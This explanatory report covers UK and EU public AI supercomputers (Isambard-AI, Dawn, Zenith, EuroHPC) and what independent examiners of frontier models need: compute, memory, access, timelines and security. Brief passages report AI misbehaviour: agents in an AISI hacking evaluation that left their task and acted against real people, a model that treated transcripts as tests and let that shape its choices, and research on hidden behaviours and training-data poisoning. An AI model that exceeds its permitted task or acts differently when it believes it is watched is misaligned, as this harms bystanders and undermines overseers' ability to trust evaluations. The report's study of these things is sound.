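# Public AI Supercomputers in the UK and EU and the Independent Examination of Frontier Models

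## What examining a frontier model needs from a computer

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised chips, connected closely enough to work on a single problem. Companies own or rent most of the biggest ones and use them to train and run frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Governments have also bought some. The UK has Isambard-AI in Bristol, as well as Dawn and its successor, Zenith. The EU and its partner states share a network of machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC centres with AI equipment and support staff are called AI Factories. The EU also plans much larger, mostly privately financed sites called gigafactories.

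The UK and the EU both tied these machines to AI safety early on. The UK government announced the Bristol machine just before the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and safety research is a priority of the UK scheme for that reason (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems, and said they would need public funding and access to the best supercomputers (quoted in Bas and Acelas, *Compute for Good*, 2024).

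The case for outside examination is that the company that builds a model also tests it, chooses which results to publish and earns money from its release. An examiner independent of the developer needs both chips and the model, but public money can buy only the chips.

Public computing schemes mostly count in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour, so sixteen chips running for a day use 384 GPU hours. Chips differ in speed, so comparisons between machines often use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Some EuroHPC awards count node hours instead. A node is a server containing several chips, four in Isambard-AI's case, so it is easy to misread a figure by a factor of four. In 2024 Bas and Acelas found that the smallest request EuroHPC would accept in its AI call was 7,000 node hours, or 28,000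 GPU hours, on Vega, a Slovenian machine with four chips per node.

### Who examines, and what they can get hold of

Independent examiners are public bodies, university groups or non-profits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. University groups mostly publish research on methods, using models that anyone can obtain. METR, the best-known non-profit tester, takes no payment for its evaluations but uses access and usage credit that companies give it, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also tests some models after release with no company involved, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

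What an examiner can do depends on how the developer released the model. The news agency AAP defines open-weight models as those that let users download, run and customise the underlying system. The weights, also called parameters, are the trained numbers that make up the model. An examiner who has the weights can put the model on a public supercomputer, retrain it and record what happens inside it.

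A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, and outsiders send it text and get text back. Public chips then help only with supporting work: generating test questions, rehearsing an evaluation on an open-weight model, or running a second model to grade the answers. This work is useful but needs little computing power. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a 2026 study of how compressing a model affects its safety, grading 21,096 answers took about 15 GPU hours on a laptop.

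The obstacle to placing closed weights on a public machine is security, not hardware, because the weights are among the most valuable and dangerous things these companies own. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, it described encrypting the model's saved copies and isolating its development systems more strictly. A university computing centre would have to offer comparable security. Bas and Acelas proposed a secure public cluster where researchers could fine-tune and inspect frontier models, but developers would still have to agree to hand over their weights.

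Even text-in, text-out access depends on the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers withhold them, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). More public chips would not have changed AISI's position in those weeks.

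### Testing behaviour through the developer's service

Behavioural testing means giving a model questions or tasks and judging what it does. Examiners test a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model, to a version called "railfree", and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

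The examiner's own computer hardly matters for such work. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle psychiatric cases, tested each model on 1,048 cases under each questioning strategy and logged 95.4 hours of running time in total. That figure combines time on the researchers' own A100 chips, which ran the open-weight models, with time spent waiting for GPT, Claude and Gemini to reply. It excludes the computing behind those replies, because outsiders cannot observe it.

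An examiner mainly needs money, because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of those models as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If an examiner runs 1,000 long tasks in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 each time, the bill is $16,000 for reading and $4,000 for writing, before any discount for repeated text. An award of GPU hours covers none of this. Bas and Acelas proposed that the AI Office provide API credits alongside computing time, partly so that researchers would not be limited to models whose providers agree to host them on EuroHPC machines.

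### Running and altering a large open-weight model

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has narrowed a good deal, so examining open models can reveal more about the systems that worry people. On tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 followed within days, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was on par with September's closed models, not the newest one.

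Running a frontier model requires, first, enough memory to hold all its parameters. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) for its parameters alone. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report that each four-chip node of Isambard-AI has 384 GB of fast memory. The model would therefore need at least three nodes, which provide 1,152 GB and leave about 150 GB for a running record of the text being processed. That record grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous conversations, so four nodes, or sixteen chips, would be more comfortable. Each node also has 512 GB of slower memory that could hold the overflow, but using it would slow the model down.

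| What the chips must hold | Memory | Four-chip nodes of 384 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 3 |
| One trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits | about 1,400 GB | 4 |
| Full retraining of one trillion parameters | about 16,000 GB | 42 |

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the sizes for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. The weights alone would nearly fill its four nodes, so a practical set-up needs five or more. The last row uses sixteen bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb for fully retraining a model. Retraining needs this much memory because the chips must also hold the corrections that training calculates and a running history of them. Most examiners use less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small number of extra ones.

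Models like Kimi K3 need a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic they do. Kimi K3 consists of many sub-networks called experts and uses 16 of 896 for any given token. All 2.8 trillion of its parameters have to be in memory, but it uses only 104 billion at a time, so it does roughly the arithmetic of a 104-billion-parameter model. An examiner therefore needs many chips at once, even for a job that takes few hours. Sixteen chips would use up an award of 10,000 GPU hours in 625 hours, or 26 days.

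Published audits show that 10,000 hours can support a substantial amount of work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a tendency that a model does not normally display, by retraining a few of its parameters. The study used about 541 GPU hours in all. The main part was 993 short runs, none longer than 89 GPU minutes, on five models that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditor needs the model's weights and must know which tendency to look for. The models were also small enough to fit on one or two chips, so the total is a poor guide to what the same audit would need on a frontier-size model.

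Computing time rises quickly with model size. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers trained reward models, which score other models' answers. Each pass through the data took 64 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,280 for one with 70 billion. Testing a finished 70-billion-parameter model took half an hour. The whole project used 55,000 GPU hours. The training runs listed in the paper account for about half of that, assuming each 8-billion-parameter model made a single pass. Anyone deciding how much computing time to award should allow for similar overhead, since papers' headline figures rarely include failed and exploratory runs.

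### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They need enough memory to hold the weights, as running the model does, plus storage for the recorded activations. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each passing on 7,168 numbers per token. Recording all of them at two bytes per number takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so a modest sample of a million tokens takes 1.3 terabytes.

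The recent studies that give clear accounts of their computing used much smaller models. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) retrained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters while penalising changes in chosen internal layers. Together with ordinary retraining runs, two of them on a 14-billion-parameter model, this took about 120 GPU hours on a single workstation chip. The compression study mentioned earlier, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), probed the internals of even smaller models and reports about 150 GPU hours and $25 in API fees for the whole project. Neither figure shows how much computing interpretability needs on a frontier model. By the memory calculation, that work needs at least sixteen chips for as long as the researcher wants to continue investigating.

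The compression study shows that a model compressed to fit on fewer chips may not keep the original's safety behaviour, even if it still writes well. An examiner who tests only the compressed copy could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the original. Kimi K3 largely avoids this problem because Moonshot trained it to run at 4 bits and released it that way.

Outsiders depend on the developer for information about a closed model's internals. Anthropic used interpretability tools on test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of them it found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) fairly objects that the company gives little indication of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. But outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's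 measurement without the weights, however much public computing they had.

### Training small models from scratch

Some safety questions concern training itself, and the cleanest way to answer them is to train several models that differ in one respect. Of the four kinds of examination, this one needs the most computing power. It also suits a public supercomputer best, because it doesn't require any developer's agreement.

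In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how the finished model behaves. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers asked the models questions that each had one aligned and one misaligned answer. On questions that the added documents covered, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, and the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

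Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours. The ordinary model started from a checkpoint left over from an earlier project, so the new training took roughly 60,000 hours. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs from different random starting points, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% in the model trained on bad examples may not be. Three runs of each variant would have settled the question, using about 240,000 GPU hours in total.

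Training smaller models takes less compute. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 32 H100s for six to seven days per variant, or around 5,000 GPU hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the earlier project whose checkpoint Tice and colleagues used, ran on 128 H100s under a commercial contract worth $476,000, which few university groups could afford.

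Researchers already use public machines for this kind of work. Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol centre for time on Isambard-AI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later paper from the same non-profit, Geodesic Research, credits AISI with granting the group access and says only that support made the work possible. The group also used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write training documents and grade answers, so the work still depended partly on the developers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of whether removing hazardous data makes biological models safer, also ran on Isambard-AI. These projects use a tiny share of the machine. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply at most about 48 million GPU hours a year, and a 20,000-hour run is 0.04% of that.

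### What stays out of reach

An examiner might also want to train a frontier-size model under controlled conditions, to see when in training a dangerous ability appears, but this could take a long time. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 5,448 chips together do about 2.2 × 10^18. A training run of 10^25 operations, the size above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, would take them about 53 days. A run fifty times larger, of 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about seven years.

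The calculation assumes that each run uses every chip on the machine, with no other users and no breakdowns. Its speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip is about 40% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, based on the cluster data in Bas and Acelas. That may be a little high. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Each used 20,000 chip-hours, which works out at 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At that speed, the two runs in the calculation would take 67 days and more than nine years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might, at best, halve these times.

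A national supercomputer could just about train a model large enough for the EU to presume systemic risk, if all other work on it stopped for two months. Examining a model does not require this, and the other work in this field uses between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand GPU hours.

### How long an examiner has

GPU hours are useful to an examiner only if they are available during the testing period. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had before OpenAI's releases. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, OpenAI's document gives 15 days and METR's gives three weeks. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and worked on it for three weeks. One to three weeks is therefore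 standard for work that could affect a release. Sixteen chips running continuously for three weeks use about 8,000 GPU hours, which is plenty for supporting work if the examiner already holds the award when the model arrives.

After a model's release, examiners have more time, until the next model arrives. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on 4 September, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies a model, is dated 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks later, on 9 November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared between the two, on 22 September. Moonshot published the weights of its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source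 3T-Class Model*, and those of K3.1 Pro a little over three months later.

An examiner who wants to report on a model while it is current thus has two to three months for the whole job, including the application for computing time. If a scheme takes three months to decide, the model will usually have a successor by the time the computing hours are available. Research on training methods is less time-sensitive, since a result about filtered data still applies after any one product is replaced.

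### What priority can mean, and what to ask of each machine

Officials often say that safety research has "priority" on a public machine, which can mean three different arrangements. A reserved share sets aside a fixed part of the machine's hours but doesn't limit how long approval takes. A faster queue starts a user's jobs ahead of other people's, which helps only if the user already has an award and was being delayed by a wait for chips. A dedicated call is a competition open only to safety projects. It spares them from competing with drug discovery or climate modelling, but AI developers don't plan model releases around its dates. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe the priority in the UK scheme as a place among its "mission areas", which as it stands is none of these three arrangements.

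Isambard-AI's designers planned for two ways of running work: a queue, in which a job starts when chips come free, and a reservation with fixed start and stop times. A reservation may be what an examiner needs most when the testing window is short, for example when they know they will have access to a model for three weeks from a set date.

Five questions apply to every machine and scheme. The first is who may apply, because rules written for universities or start-ups can unintentionally shut out a non-profit or a government tester. The second is how much computing time an applicant can get, and the largest and smallest awards both matter. The 28,000-hour minimum that Bas and Acelas found in 2024 was about a thousand times what one well-known fine-tuning project had needed. The same call limited inference, meaning the running of a finished model, to 10% of an award, which all but excludes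 evaluation. The third is whether the hours arrive soon enough to be used in the one to three weeks before a release or the two to three months after it.

The memory and make of the chips can also determine whether a computer is suitable. Most of the studies above name Nvidia chips, but Dawn has about 1,000 Intel chips, and a three-week window is too short for moving software between the two.

The last requirement is security, which became harder to meet in 2026. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents it had given internet access in a hacking evaluation had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating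 dangerous capabilities* (2026). A shared research computer with hundreds of unrelated users would need equivalent protections before anyone ran such a test on it.

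## Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith, the UK's public AI supercomputers

The UK allocates time on its public AI supercomputers to researchers and companies through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). AIRR began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In 2026, a second Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn on the government's list.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a node. Each GH200 combines an H100 graphics processor, which has 96 GB of fast memory, with a conventional processor, which has 128 GB of slower memory. The two processors can use each other's memory, so a node has a shared pool of about 864 GB, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

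Published costs for Isambard-AI vary with what they include. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware, data centre and cooling at over £200 million, or over £300 million with five or six years of electricity and staff. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, gives £225 million. In *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (University of Bristol), Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, valued a single GH200 chip at around £25,000. At that price the full set comes to about £136 million, so the chips probably make up more than half of Olson's figure.

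The project moved fast by public standards. Government officials first called the university on 18 August 2023 and announced the award on 13 September. Bristol had proposed 3,000 chips, but the government asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt power supply could run. A first phase of 168 chips was in place by March 2024, and the designers expected the full machine to be in service by the end of that year. It officially launched on 17 July 2025, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025), and ordinary users started in August, two years after the first call. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, still found the speed "remarkable".

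Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later. The ranking is based on a test of 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for weather and physics simulations but much less for AI. Many companies also never enter their clusters. Capacity in GPU hours is more useful to an examiner, and Isambard-AI can provide at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year.

Olson reports that the machine runs at more than 90% of capacity, with the rest kept free to prevent long queues, and the University of Bristol says that every call for access has been oversubscribed. London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but saw signs that demand was starting to reach the limit.

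Still, examining a model takes a small part of the machine. Isambard-AI could run 340 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once, with each copy stored at 8 bits on four nodes, or 272 copies of Kimi K3, at five nodes each. An examiner who kept one copy of the trillion-parameter model running all year would use about 140,000 GPU hours, or 0.3% of the machine's yearly total.

McIntosh-Smith told ITPro that Isambard-AI could train trillion-parameter models in a matter of weeks, and could train the latest versions of ChatGPT from scratch. The first claim is plausible for models like Kimi K3 that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training such a model with 104 billion parameters used per token on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, or seven weeks on the whole machine at the higher of the two speeds used earlier. The second claim looks doubtful for 2026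 models. If training them takes around 5 × 10^26 operations, Isambard-AI would need years.

Bristol is also preparing an inference service, which would run models centrally and let many users send them text. This could save examiners a lot of setup if the service offers the open-weight models they want to test. It would probably not help interpretability researchers, who need access to a model's internals, not just its answers.

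### Dawn and Zenith

Dawn has 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550 chips, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), enough for about 9 million GPU hours a year. It ranked 117th in the world in November 2026. In January 2026, the government announced funding to upgrade it with AMD chips (Fields, *UK supercomputer gets £36m boost and AMD's latest AI chips*, 2026).

The upgrade became a separately named machine, Zenith, which Cambridge officially launched on 10 June 2026, according to Munson (2026) in *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer*. Early-access users gained access in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The government's page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. The University of Cambridge's *UK Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* still presents Dawn and Zenith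 together, so Dawn may well remain in use, but new applicants should probably plan for Zenith.

Zenith very likely had 72 nodes, with 576 graphics chips in total, in June 2026. This estimate is based on that month's TOP500 world ranking, which placed an unnamed Cambridge machine 68th. The machine has the same processors as Zenith and is very likely the same system. TOP500 lists it with 156,672 "cores", a count that combines the conventional processors' cores with the graphics chips' internal units. Each Zenith node has 128 conventional cores and eight AMD MI355X chips with 256 units each, or 2,176 "cores" in total, so the listed count equals exactly 72 nodes. Cambridge may have added nodes since.

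| | Isambard-AI | Zenith |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | 5,448 | 576 (inferred) |
| Fast memory per chip | 96 GB | 288 GB |
| Fast memory per node | 384 GB | 2,304 GB |
| GPU hours a year at full use | 47.7 million | 5.0 million |
| Chips set aside for one copy of Kimi K3 | 20 | 8 |
| Copies of Kimi K3 at once | 272 | 72 |

Zenith has about a tenth as many chips as Isambard-AI but nearly a third as much fast memory, which matters more than the number of chips for examining large models. Kimi K3 fits inside a single Zenith node with about 900 GB to spare. An award of 10,000 GPU hours would run Kimi K3 for 21 days on twenty Isambard-AI chips, or for 52 days on eight Zenith chips.

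ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers* reports £36 million in funding and a sixfold gain in capacity. The new machine reaches 34.8 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on the 64-bit test, less than double Dawn's 19. The sixfold figure presumably refers to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

AIRR may not get all of Zenith's time, either. Another programme, the National Compute Resource, helped pay for it, and Cambridge designed it for scientific simulation as well as AI. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports that only fusion researchers will use Sunrise, a Cambridge machine announced alongside Zenith, so it is no use to examiners.

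### What a change of chip costs

Most AI researchers write their code in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit that calls routines supplied by the chip's maker (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD). Code that stays within PyTorch can usually move between makers with few changes. But the programs that serve large models quickly often contain parts written for one make of chip, and someone has to write and test a separate version of those parts for any other make. The Nvidia version usually comes first. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues gave Nvidia's mature software as one reason for choosing its chips in 2023.

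Code written for Nvidia chips should be easier to move to Zenith than it was to Dawn. PyTorch refers to Zenith's AMD chips by the same name as Nvidia's, so the code "generally runs unchanged", according to the University of Cambridge. PyTorch uses a different name for Dawn's Intel chips, so even a simple script may need editing.

Zenith's users have to install their own Python packages, and PyTorch's website sometimes lags behind AMD's latest software. The usual tool for starting a PyTorch job, torchrun, works only within one node, because communication between nodes fails. This doesn't affect an examiner whose model fits in one node. Cambridge supports two other ways of starting larger jobs, which someone training models from scratch would need, because a training run of 20,000 chip-hours at H100 speed would take more than three months on one node's eight chips.

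All this comes from the people who run the machine, who have good reason to be encouraging. There is little evidence from safety researchers themselves. Tice and colleagues, and the team that filtered training data for protein models, both used Isambard-AI. That is weak evidence that safety researchers prefer Nvidia, since Isambard-AI also has most of the available hours.

EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, says that delays to the next national machine have at least given scientists time to adapt many common programs to graphics chips, though users of more specialised programs are still adapting theirs (EPCC, 2026). Interpretability tools, like those specialised programs, have few users, so adapting them to AMD chips may also be slow.

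Isambard-AI has a compatibility problem too, because its conventional processors use the Arm design, whereas most servers use x86. A program compiled for one won't run directly on the other. McIntosh-Smith told ITPro that people who already use the public cloud can mostly run their code straight away. That is plausible for PyTorch scripts, but the simulated offices and computer networks in which examiners test AI agents often come as ready-made x86 packages, which users would have to rebuild for Isambard-AI. Zenith's conventional processors are x86.

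### How Isambard-AI keeps its users apart

Close to 4,000 people had used Isambard-AI by its first anniversary. Access starts with a project, which has a lead researcher, a quota of computing time and an end date. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides by Williams and Alam from April 2024, describes how team members then get in. The lead researcher invites each member, who signs in through their own institution and confirms their identity with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. The portal checks that the person belongs to the project. The system then issues a short-lived certificate for connecting, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

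Administrators connect by a separate route, using accounts in Amazon's cloud service and a private network, and receive only the rights their job requires. Williams and Alam also planned to send activity logs to an off-site security centre, linked to a switch that could cut the machine off from the network.

Once jobs are running, the network hardware provides much of the separation between them. It labels each packet of data and blocks traffic between groups with different labels. Users cannot see or change these labels. The main storage servers run no user programs, which removes one way of attacking them.

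McIntosh-Smith and colleagues called the overall arrangement "soft" multi-tenancy and described a plan to harden it later. Soft separation generally suits groups that do not want to attack each other, whereas hard separation is meant to hold even when one of them is hostile. Their description dates from 2024, and Bristol may have strengthened the system since.

### Could a developer put confidential weights there?

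Isambard-AI's designers wrote that they aimed to protect it against sponsored hackers and corporate espionage. Razor wire surrounds the site. The company Prima Mente has used Isambard-AI to study Alzheimer's disease with sensitive blood-test data from the National Health Service.

But its arrangements for such material were incomplete in 2026. In February, *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) listed checks on who gets computing time as operational, but the equivalent procedures for sensitive data as still in progress. Under those procedures, the data's owner would approve access and review it periodically, which a developer would surely want for its model weights. Bristol's new data facility was due in spring 2026 but was still under construction at the machine's first anniversary.

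Anthropic has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on a project that used Isambard-AI. They found that a few hundred corrupted documents in the training data were enough to compromise a language model. Bristol's account of the project doesn't mention Anthropic placing the weights of its commercial models on the machine, and the published descriptions of Isambard-AI don't mention any other developer doing so.

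From Bristol's description of the general service, we can infer that a developer could reasonably refuse to put its newest weights there. Soft separation is weak protection for a file that a hostile state might want, especially on a machine with thousands of users. Theft of weights is also harder to recover from than theft of most data, because a thief who copies them once can run the model indefinitely.

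Researchers need Isambard-AI's fast connections, but these would also help a thief steal a model. In 2024 its links to the academic network totalled 20 gigabits a second, and Bristol planned to raise that to 200. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would take under seven minutes to copy out at the full 20 gigabits a second, and 40 seconds at 200. A secure facility would limit outgoing traffic so tightly that the same copy would take weeks.

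A sealed-off section of Isambard-AI would be easier to defend. The 168 chips of the first phase have their own storage and are housed apart from the rest, in a modular data centre shared with Isambard 3, a smaller supercomputer built from conventional processors. They have about 16,000 GB of fast memory, which is enough to run ten copies of a trillion-parameter model and barely enough to retrain one in full. Reserving them would take up 3% of Isambard-AI's capacity. Bristol would still have to cut the shared connections, restrict its own administrators and let the developer test the result. A company might agree to try this first with a model it had already retired, because a leak would do less damage. The layout seems to allow this arrangement, but it is not a Bristol plan.

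### Funding and expansion

In March 2023 an independent review recommended that the UK create AIRR, with at least 3,000 AI chips. The government set up a £900 million supercomputing fund, part of which paid for Isambard-AI. After the July 2024 general election, the new Labour government scrapped £1.3 billion earmarked for a much larger machine in Edinburgh and for expanding AIRR. Labour and the Conservatives have argued ever since over whether that money had been allocated. Isambard-AI was already under contract and went ahead.

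Ministers changed course within a year. In January 2025 they promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and by that summer they had announced £750 million for Edinburgh. The 2025 Compute Roadmap repeated the target and pledged more than £1 billion towards it.

McIntosh-Smith told ITPro that the starting point for the target already includes Isambard-AI. Twenty times its 5,448 chips would be about 109,000. Zenith is the only addition so far. Each of its chips matches perhaps two and a half H100s on peak AI arithmetic, so it adds the equivalent of about 1,400 H100s. That brings the total to roughly 6,900, with four years left to meet the target.

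Zenith's price suggests that the target will be hard to meet with the money pledged. If £36 million bought 576 chips and everything around them, the cost was about £62,500 per chip. Reaching 109,000 H100-equivalents would take about 41,000 more of these chips, which would cost about £2.5 billion at that price. The government may be counting on later chips that do far more work per pound. But Isambard-AI's five-year contract also ends in 2030, and although the machine could last another year or two, its replacement will need funding too.

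Progress on Edinburgh's machine is slow. EPCC opened bidding at the end of July 2026, expects to name a winner in early 2027 and plans to start the service in the first quarter of 2028. The machine will have up to 24 megawatts of power, nearly five times Isambard-AI's supply. The make of its chips depends on who wins the contract, so examiners can't prepare software for it yet. It will also serve every branch of science. ARCHER2, the national machine it replaces, closes more than a year before it arrives, so many of ARCHER2's users will be looking for another machine to use in the meantime.

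The University of Bristol wants to build a successor to Isambard-AI in the field opposite. Olson reports that the university has secured ten times as much electrical power and is seeking funding.

The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to forecast demand. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates that demand will grow from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national programmes meet about 15% of today's demand. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 15% of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The forecast is therefore a weak basis for deciding how much to build.

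Company clusters are much larger. Olson reports that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. That is forty times as many as Isambard-AI has, enough to supply Isambard-AI's yearly total of GPU hours in nine days. Even if AIRR reaches its 2030 target, it will have the equivalent of about half as many chips as Anthropic can already use at that one site.

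## How outside researchers get time on the UK machines

Anyone in the UK can apply for time on Isambard-AI. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, isn't allowed to award hours or extend projects, and it has no general test access for people who only want to try out their code, according to its *Applying for Access*. BriCS lists three bodies that allocate time. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, runs the open routes with the government's science department. Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies, serves start-ups. The University of Bristol has 5% of the machine for its own staff, according to *The Isambard supercomputers* (Williams, 2025).

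The University of Bristol's 5% share would come to as much as 2.4 million GPU hours a year, but only the university's permanent academics can apply for it, and each award is considerably smaller than UKRI's smallest. None of the three bodies has an application route for AI safety research.

Every AIRR project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the UK, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. An American non-profit such as METR would therefore probably need a British organisation to lead the application.

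### Gateway and Rapid Access

Most examiners would start with Gateway, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours on either Isambard-AI or Zenith and takes applications all year. Successful applicants have three months to use the hours. Universities, companies, charities and other non-profits can apply. The project lead only needs a contract with their organisation that outlasts the project, so a postdoctoral researcher could lead one.

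UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a light review by one member of the team that runs the scheme. The reviewer looks at what is new in the project's use of AI, what the project will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or "other relevant policy priorities". AI safety could count as one of those other priorities, but the applicant would have to argue that it does.

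UKRI now aims to allocate Gateway hours every fortnight and estimates that successful applicants will get access a month after applying. Under its earlier guidance (UKRI, 2025), it reviewed applications monthly and the wait could be two months. But access has become less certain. Under the earlier guidance, UKRI made three basic checks: whether the project was in scope, whether the machine would add value and whether anything in the compliance forms raised concern. It now sorts applications into three tiers and, when hours are short, chooses partly at random within a tier. Unsuccessful applicants have to apply again.

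First-time users get preference in that draw. This suits a scheme meant to introduce people to supercomputers, but it disadvantages a safety group that applies again whenever an important model is released. Researchers can apply as often as they like, provided each application stands alone.

Rapid Access applicants can get 20,000 GPU hours for three months, and UKRI aims to have them on the machine within two weeks. It is the only AIRR route fast enough to be much use during the one to three weeks that outside testers usually get before a release. However, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, Rapid Access is open only to small and medium-sized businesses developing AI products that are not yet on the market. A start-up that builds testing tools could probably qualify, but a university group could not.

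Both routes allow one top-up of 50% for projects that have used more than 90% of their hours and still have time left. Neither route provides funding.

Non-academic organisations may have to contribute their own resources. If a small company or non-profit applies to do a feasibility study or industrial research, the computing can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs, and the applicant must cover the rest, for example in staff time. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45%. Universities are exempt. UKRI's guidance also restricts "fundamental research" to research organisations, so a charity without that status would have to present its safety work as one of the other categories.

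### The larger calls

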